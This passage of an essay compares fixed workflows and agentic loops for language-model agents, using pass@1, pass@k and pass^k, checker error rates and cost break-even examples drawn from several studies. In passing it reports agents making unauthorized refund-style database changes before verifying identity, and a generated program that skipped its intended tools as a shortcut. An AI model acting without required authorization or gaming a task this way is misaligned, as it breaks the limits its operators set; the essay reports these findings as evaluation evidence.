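Both scores are on a scale rather than pass/fail. A language model rates the final result for correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity, and the tool score compares the tool calls with a reference log. An agent that reaches a good answer through different calls gets a lower tool score, while a workflow derived from similar logs has an advantage. Steadier scores can't be converted to pass^k without a pass mark, and a configuration that always scored just below the mark would have a pass^k of zero.

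Hao and colleagues also report that their workflows cost at least 24% more to run than ReAct and AFlow. In the COBOL study, the agentic arm cost more and used up to 3.5 times as many tokens. A bounded design's cost evidently depends on how many model calls its author or generator included.

### A state machine that lost to a plain agent

A bounded design can also reduce success. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested one on τ-Knowledge, an extension of τ-bench to banking with 97 tasks and policies spread over 698 documents. The bounded arm was a state machine with phases such as greeting, verification, planning and execution. Code controlled the transitions between phases, and the model could use only the tools allowed in the current phase. The agentic arm was a plain agent with all the tools and no phases.

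Five models each attempted every task once in each arm. In one arm, the prompt contained exactly the documents the task required, and in the other, the agent had to search for them.

| Model | Documents supplied: plain agent | Documents supplied: state machine | Search: plain agent | Search: state machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 52.7% | 38.8% | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 46.2% | 20.0% | 21.1% | 7.5% |
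| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1% | 14.7% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.8% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 9.4% |

With the documents supplied, the state machine did significantly worse on four of the five models, by 14 to 27 points when paired by task. The exception was Qwen3.5-Flash. With search, it did significantly worse only on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, by 14 points. Given how often the arms disagreed, a study of about 95 tasks can reliably detect gaps of at least 14 points with the documents supplied and 10 with search, so this one could easily have missed smaller differences.

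Lim and colleagues also add up the disagreements across all five models. The plain agent won 95 to 22 with the documents supplied but only 37 to 24 with search, and they report that this change is significant (p = 0.003). The calculation counts each of the 97 tasks up to five times as if the results were independent, so the true p-value is probably larger.

One trial per task cannot show repeatability directly, but the scores rule out some reversals, because pass^2 always lies between the square of pass@1 and pass@1. If the measured rates for DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the documents supplied are accurate, the plain agent's pass^2 is at least 21.3% (0.462²) and the state machine's is at most 20.0%, so the state machine would lose on pass^2 as well. The same holds for Claude Haiku 4.5, where the corresponding bounds are 6.3% and 5.3%. For the other three models, the state machine could still score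 higher on pass^2, and for all five it could score higher on pass^k for larger k.

The state machine's database changes had correct arguments less often than the plain agent's in nine of the ten conditions. On Haiku with the documents supplied, the share was 16.7% for the state machine and 51.5% for the plain agent. The state machine also got stuck repeating failed calls more often, and on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with search it cost more than three times as much per task ($0.072 against $0.022).

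The state machine did not provide the expected safety benefit either. Its phases were meant to make the agent verify a customer's identity before changing anything. But the code checked this when choosing a phase, so a model in the wrong phase could still make a change. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the state machine made an unauthorized change in 4.4% of tasks, compared with 4.3% for the plain agent.

Lim and colleagues then removed the phases and built the rule into the tools, which blocked any change attempted before verification. None of the 467 changes went through without verification, and the agent passed 49.0% of tasks, about the same as the plain agent's 46.2%. This design is close to the gate that Sikaroudi tested on airline bookings. Lim and colleagues tested it on only one model, with one run per task.

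A third arm gave the plain agent three files of written advice on procedures, conversation and searching. This arm is also agentic, since the model could ignore the advice. An earlier version of the study compared unpaired averages and reported that the files helped on four of five models, but that finding did not hold under paired tests.

The choice of simulated customer can also affect a comparison. The plain Qwen3.5-Flash agent made unauthorized changes in 32.0% of tasks when a weaker model played the customer and in 10.4% when a stronger one did. The written advice appeared to cut the rate by two thirds with the weaker customer but made no difference with the stronger one. Two configurations tested against different simulated customers could therefore seem to differ in reliability for a reason unrelated to their design.

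### Fixed workflows and agent loops on 19 benchmarks

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs on a wider range of tasks in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. They built a fixed workflow by hand for each of 19 benchmarks, including puzzles, medical calculations, planning and customer service. The agentic arm was a ReAct loop with the same tools, some of which call a language model on a narrow subtask. Both arms used DeepSeek-V3.1. The table gives the success rates for eight of the benchmarks and the average over all 19.

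| Benchmark | Fixed workflow | ReAct loop | One model call, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on financial reports (FinQA) | 75% | 32% | 62% |
| Income tax calculation | 50% | 15% | 11% |
| Tracking objects through a story | 58% | 36% | 35% |
| Work in a medical records system | 87% | 69% | 0% |
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 52% | 56% | 11% |
| Word problems about tables | 90% | 97% | 87% |
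| Date puzzles | 84% | 93% | 52% |
| Questions on a table of penguins | 63% | 72% | 93% |
| Average of all 19 | 64% | 56% | 47% |

The fixed workflow scored higher on 12 benchmarks and the ReAct loop on seven. If each design were equally likely to win each benchmark, a split at least this uneven would occur 36% of the time. The fixed workflow's average lead of 7.8 points is stronger evidence because it takes the size of the differences into account. Treating the 19 benchmarks as a sample gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 15 points for that lead. The financial reports and income tax benchmarks contribute just over half of it, and without them the lead is 4.2 points.

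The fixed workflows also cost less than half as much to run on average ($0.70 per 100 tasks against $1.66). However, the researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning them on validation data, while the ReAct loop used a default prompt generated from a short description of the task. This is a fair comparison of a tuned workflow with an off-the-shelf agent, but it doesn't show how a ReAct loop would do after the same effort, which a team choosing between the designs would need to know.

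On the penguin questions, a single model call without tools scored 93%, higher than ReAct or the fixed workflow, which both split the work into steps. This shows that dividing up a task can itself hurt performance. The fixed workflow scored lower than ReAct, but these results give little reason to use either.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a configuration that gave the model more freedom than the fixed workflows but less chance to react than ReAct. For each task, the model wrote a complete program of tool calls before seeing any results, and then the program ran. Its success rate averaged 49%, below both the fixed workflows and ReAct, so success didn't rise or fall steadily with autonomy.

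Kumar and colleagues report no repeated-trial measure. One might have been useful, because they give two scores for the ReAct loop on the murder mysteries, 62% and 48%, but present both as the same result. The fixed workflow scored 68%, so its lead on that benchmark is either 6 or 20 points.

Some of the automatically generated workflows contained no model calls. For trip planning, one such program solved 97% of the problems, compared with 21% for the handmade workflow and 16% for ReAct. A deterministic program gives the same answer every time, so its pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are all 97%. ReAct would have a better best case only if it solved more than 97% of the problems at least once, despite an average success rate of 16%.

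This worked because trip planning is a search problem with regular inputs, which a program can read with simple pattern matching. Kumar and colleagues consider the program a kind of shortcut because it ignored the tools that the designers meant it to use. It would still be the best arm on every measure in the table below for a deployer whose requests always take that form.

### Who led on each measure

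The table shows the leading arm in each study. A blank means that the study did not report the measure.

| Study | Tasks and trials | pass@1 | Best case (pass@k) | All trials (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 25 medical cases, 10 trials | Bounded, 88% to 51% | | Bounded, 72% to 16% at k = 10 |
| Lwin and Kumar | 382 programs, number of trials not stated | Agentic, by 1.6 to 3.4 points | | |
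| Hao and colleagues | Four domains, repeated runs, graded scores | | | |
| Lim and colleagues | 97 banking tasks, 1 trial | Agentic, significantly on 4 of 5 models with documents supplied | | |
| Kumar and colleagues | 19 benchmarks, no repeated-trial measure | Bounded on 12, agentic on 7 | | |

None of the five studies shows the claimed pattern. None has a best-case result, so nobody has yet shown an agentic arm gaining an advantage over a bounded arm on the same model when given several attempts. Only the medical study measured success in all trials, and its bounded arm was ahead from the first attempt. Four of the studies have single-attempt results, with the bounded arm ahead in two and the agentic arm ahead in the other two.

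The medical study ran every case ten times, and the tax pilot by Santos ran every case five times. Anyone with the per-case results could fill in some of the missing entries by calculating pass@k and pass^k for both arms, without new experiments.

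## Which measure should decide a deployment?

A deployer choosing between the two arms needs to know what a correct result is worth, what a wrong one costs, and whether anything catches a wrong result before it takes effect. Suppose the system attempts every request once, a correct result is worth V and a failure loses L. The average value per request is:

V × pass@1 − L × (1 − pass@1) = (V + L) × pass@1 − L

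If V and L are the same for both arms, the arm with the higher pass@1 is better, however harmful failures are. Ten failures on one task do as much harm as one failure on each of ten tasks, so harmful failures alone are no reason to prefer pass^k. Pass@k and pass^k become relevant when the value of one attempt depends on the results of others. Pass@k fits a deployment where failed attempts are harmless and a correct attempt can be identified, while pass^k fits one where a single failure spoils a whole run of k.

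Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success matters and pass^k for agents where consistency is essential, and notes that in coding the first try often matters most. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pass@k where a person can choose the best of several outputs, and pass^k for agents that run without human oversight. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) also prefers pass^k for production, on the grounds that agents there must work on the first attempt, but the chance of first-attempt success is pass@1.

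*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, recommends pass@1 for claims about deployment and pass@k for claims about capability, and warns against switching between them to make a result look better. The choice matters because this training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64, as the model comes to rely on its usual approach and no longer produces the unlikely ones that occasionally work.

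### Retrying until a checker accepts

Pass@k assumes a perfect checker, but a real test suite, second model or human reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose the checker accepts a correct result with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. The system delivers the first result that the checker accepts and gives up after k tries. The chance that the checker rejects any one try is:

q = 1 − pa − (1 − p)b

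To deliver a correct result on the third try, the system needs two rejections and then an accepted correct result, which has probability q² × pa. Adding up the k possible tries gives a geometric series:

chance of delivering a correct result = pa × (1 − q^k) / (1 − q)

chance of delivering a wrong result = (1 − p)b × (1 − q^k) / (1 − q)

With p = 0.6, a = 0.95, b = 0.2 and k = 5, q is 0.35. The system delivers a correct result 87% of the time and a wrong one 12% of the time, and it almost never returns no result. Pass@5 is 99%. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds if the system makes all k attempts at once and picks randomly among those the checker accepts.

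More tries would barely help. As k grows, the chance of a correct delivery approaches pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), which is 87.7% here. As Aksu (2026) puts it in *Odds Law*, the checker multiplies the odds that a result is correct by a/b. Here it turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into about 7 to 1. Halving b would raise the limit to 93%, while a checker that never rejected a correct result would raise it only to 88%.

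On tasks the configuration rarely gets right, retries mostly give the checker more chances to accept a wrong result. With p = 0.05 and the same checker, the chance of delivering a wrong result rises from 19% with one try to 59% with five.

Some real checkers are much worse than this one. Iyengar analysed eight language models that judged answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On average they accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, with p = 0.6, five tries would deliver a correct answer 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. Adding judges didn't help, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and taking the majority of nine verdicts raised success by up to 4.8 points.

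Agents may also check their own work poorly. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents build 50 software projects from written requirements. They traced most failures to missed requirements and inadequate self-checking.

### Code with a test suite

The earlier 100-task example, in which the bounded arm covers 55 requests and the agentic arm attempts all 100, can show which arm wins in a particular deployment. Unlike before, we now assume that the bounded arm recognizes and declines the 45 requests it doesn't cover.

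Suppose the requests are bug fixes. A correct fix saves $60 of a programmer's time, and declining saves nothing because a programmer still has to fix the bug. Failed attempts cost only computing time unless the tests accept a wrong patch. The table shows what each arm delivers per 100 bugs with up to five tries, and how much a wrong patch must cost for the bounded arm to be the better choice.

| Test suite accepts | Agentic: correct | Agentic: wrong | Bounded: correct | Bounded: wrong | Break-even cost of a wrong patch |
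|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct patches, no wrong ones | 84.0 | 0 | 55.0 | 0 | None: agentic always wins |
| All correct, 2% of wrong | 83.2 | 2.3 | 55.0 | 0.0 | $731 |
| 95% of correct, 20% of wrong | 76.3 | 18.3 | 54.8 | 0.2 | $71 |
| All correct, 30% of wrong | 73.7 | 23.6 | 54.7 | 0.3 | $49 |

When tests are reliable, pass@5 is a good guide, and the agentic arm is the better choice unless wrong patches are very expensive. With weak tests, the bounded arm may be better despite the agentic arm's 29-point lead on pass@5.

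Both kinds of test suite exist. Iyengar checked HumanEval's original tests against a stricter set and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, wrong programs from the more accurate models passed the original tests more often. A developer who upgrades the model therefore needs to measure b again. Real bugs are also harder to check than benchmark bugs, since the project's existing tests evidently missed them.

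Retries cost money too. With perfect tests, the agentic arm uses about 205 runs per 100 bugs and the bounded arm 56, so each of the 29 extra fixes takes about five extra runs. If runs cost the same in both arms, the extra fixes are worth having as long as a run costs less than about $12.

### Refunds in a live database

A second attempt can't undo a refund that has already gone to the wrong account, so pass@k doesn't apply. Suppose a correct refund saves $5 of staff time, a wrong one costs $50, and declining saves nothing because staff handle the request as they do now. Per 100 requests, the agentic arm makes 59.5 correct refunds and 40.5 wrong ones, and loses about $1,728. The bounded arm makes 53.9 correct refunds and 1.1 wrong ones, passes 45 requests to staff, and gains about $215.

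Writing D for the value of declining a request, the arms break even when:

5.6 × V = 39.4 × L + 45 × D

With V = $5 and D = 0, the agentic arm is better only if a wrong refund costs less than $0.71. If each handoff to staff annoys customers enough to cost $2, the limit rises to about $3.

The bounded arm's advantage depends on declining requests it doesn't cover. If it issued a wrong refund for each of them instead, its higher failure rate would make it the worse arm at any L. At $50 per mistake, it only has to recognize and decline 7 of the 45 uncovered requests to be the better arm.

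L is often hard to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compare models by putting a dollar price on errors, delays and declined requests. They price an error in medical diagnosis by multiplying the average malpractice payout by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. This gives $333, although they also describe the price as about $1,000. When the true prices are uncertain, they recommend finding the best option over a range of prices. A break-even point serves the same purpose.

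Using a single L also ignores differences between failures. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents with equal accuracy: one misfiles documents and the other sometimes deletes them. If the two arms fail in different ways, each needs its own L.

Inconsistent treatment can do harm in itself. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims. The chance that two customers with the same request get different results is pass@2 minus pass^2, which is about 29% for the agentic arm and 2% for the bounded one.

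### Drafts that a person reviews

Suppose an employee writes a reply to a customer in 20 minutes and can read a draft in five. A usable draft saves 15 minutes, an unusable one wastes five, and a request that gets no draft saves nothing. The agentic arm saves 690 minutes per 100 requests and the bounded arm saves 803. The agentic arm would save more if reading a draft took less than about 2.5 minutes.

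If the employee can ask for another draft after rejecting one, the agentic arm gains more than the bounded arm. If a draft takes two minutes to read, the agentic arm does best with up to four drafts, saving 12.7 minutes per request against 9.9 for the bounded arm. If a draft takes five minutes to read, it does best with up to two and still trails slightly, at 7.8 minutes against 8.2. The break-even reading time is now about 4.5 minutes. Pass@k would keep rising with every extra draft, but it doesn't include the time spent reading the bad ones.

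This assumes that the employee notices every bad draft. Rabanser and colleagues argue that people can use coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability because humans review the output. They also argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. If employees approve drafts without reading them properly, b rises and the drafts become more like the refunds.

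### When one failure ends the run

Pass^k is the right measure when a customer brings the same request repeatedly and leaves after the first mistake. Suppose a company books the same trip every month for up to ten months, and leaves if a booking is wrong or declined. The expected number of correct bookings before it leaves is pass^1 + pass^2 + … + pass^10, averaged over the 100 kinds of request, which is 3.0 for the agentic arm and 4.9 for the bounded arm. The agentic arm would be ahead only if the company made a single booking.

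### How large should k be?

A common objection to both measures is that k is arbitrary. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) points out that some value of k can make anything look good. For example, rolling a 20 on a 20-sided die has a pass@100 of 99.4%. Conversely, pass^k can make a reliable configuration look bad. A configuration with p = 0.99 on every task has a pass^500 of less than 1%.

The value of k should come from the deployment. For pass@k, k is the number of tries that the budget and the checker allow. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, accepts pass@k for simple tasks that have reliable checkers and involve no people. For pass^k, k is the number of repeated runs that must all succeed.

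When the use is unknown or varied, a developer can report both best-case and repeat success for every k from 1 to the number of trials, since the same trials provide all the values. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, reports average score, pass@3 and pass^3.

The pass@k curve describes repeated attempts by the current system. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that the curve neither predicts nor limits what the system could achieve after more training. A deployer shouldn't choose an agentic configuration on the assumption that its pass@1 will soon rise to its current pass@k.

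### Customers who bring different requests

Another objection to pass^k is that a business rarely gets the same request k times. Schmid interprets pass^3 as the chance that an agent handles three consecutive rebookings, and *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents with simulated users, describes pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If those users bring unrelated requests, the correct figure is pass@1 to the power k, and using it can change which configuration scores higher. In the 100-task example, the agentic arm has a 21% chance of serving three random customers correctly, compared with 16% for the bounded arm, but its pass^3 is lower, at 37% compared with 52%.

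A second problem with the example in *AgentWorld* is that its pass^8 estimate is very noisy, because it comes from only ten trials of one task. An agent that passes eight of the ten gets a pass^8 of 2.2%. That estimate is unbiased, but if the agent's true success rate were 80%, its chance of eight successes in a row would be 17%.

Many businesses fall between the two cases, because their customers bring different versions of the same few requests. A developer can test for this by writing several versions of each type of request, with different names, dates and wording, and running each trial on a randomly chosen version. Pass^k for a type is then the chance that k customers with that type of request all get the right result.

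### Hard requests and declined requests

Attempting hard tasks can't lower an arm's pass^k on a fixed set of tasks, because an arm scores zero on any task it declines and at least zero on any task it attempts. The 50 requests on which the agentic arm has p = 0.6 add little to its pass^5, but they don't lower it.

The objection does hold for measures that divide by the success rate, because an arm could look much more consistent by succeeding less often. If the agentic arm declined those 50 requests, its pass^5 would fall from 27.1% to 23.2%, but pass^5 / pass@1 would rise from 0.46 to 0.79.

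Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k all count a polite handover and a wrong refund equally as failures. A bounded configuration therefore gets no credit for declining requests it doesn't cover, so a comparison should also report the shares of correct, wrong and declined results. If the correct response to a request is a refusal, as with a forbidden flight change, the refusal counts as a success.

### Sending each request to the better arm

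A deployer doesn't have to choose one arm for everything. Attempting a request is worth more than declining it when:

p > (L + D) / (V + L)

The threshold is 0.91 for the refunds and 0.25 for the drafts with a reading time of five minutes. *TIAR* (2026), a method for training models to decline questions, uses a special case in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a declined one 0, so the threshold is 0.5.

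*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to start with workflows and use agents only for tasks that need them. A router can apply this advice to each request by sending covered requests to the bounded arm, and the others to the agentic arm if their p is above the threshold. For the drafts, routing would save between 978 and 1,328 minutes per 100 requests, compared with 803 for the bounded arm alone. The saving is smallest if the procedure covers the requests that are easiest for the agentic arm, and largest if it covers the hardest.

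The same overlap matters when a deployer can run both arms and check the results. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a comparison of two debugging agents, defines cross-agent pass@k as the chance that at least one of several agents succeeds, and compares it with repeated runs of a single agent. With a perfect checker, running each arm once would solve between 71% and 92% of the 100 tasks, while running the agentic arm twice would solve 74%. In Iyengar's data, different models mostly failed on the same mathematics problems, so mixing two of them added only 1.6 points, compared with the 5 expected if their failures were independent.

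A router has to estimate p before the attempt. For the bounded arm, it may only need to check whether the procedure covers the request. For the agentic arm, it has to predict which requests the model will get right. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) sends difficult customer-service requests to a more careful workflow. In the retail cases where this helped, the careful workflow looked up more evidence before acting, or split a complicated order into parts and confirmed each one. Those cases show how routing can work, but they don't measure how often it fails.

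Zellinger and Thomson found that cascades, which pass a question to a larger model when a smaller model's confidence is low, usually did worse than the larger model alone when each mistake cost $0.10 or more. The results depended on how well the smaller model's uncertainty predicted its errors.

Sending the agentic arm a refund request with p = 0.95 gains $2.25 on average, and sending one with p = 0.6 loses $17, so the router must get about eight requests right to make up for one mistake.
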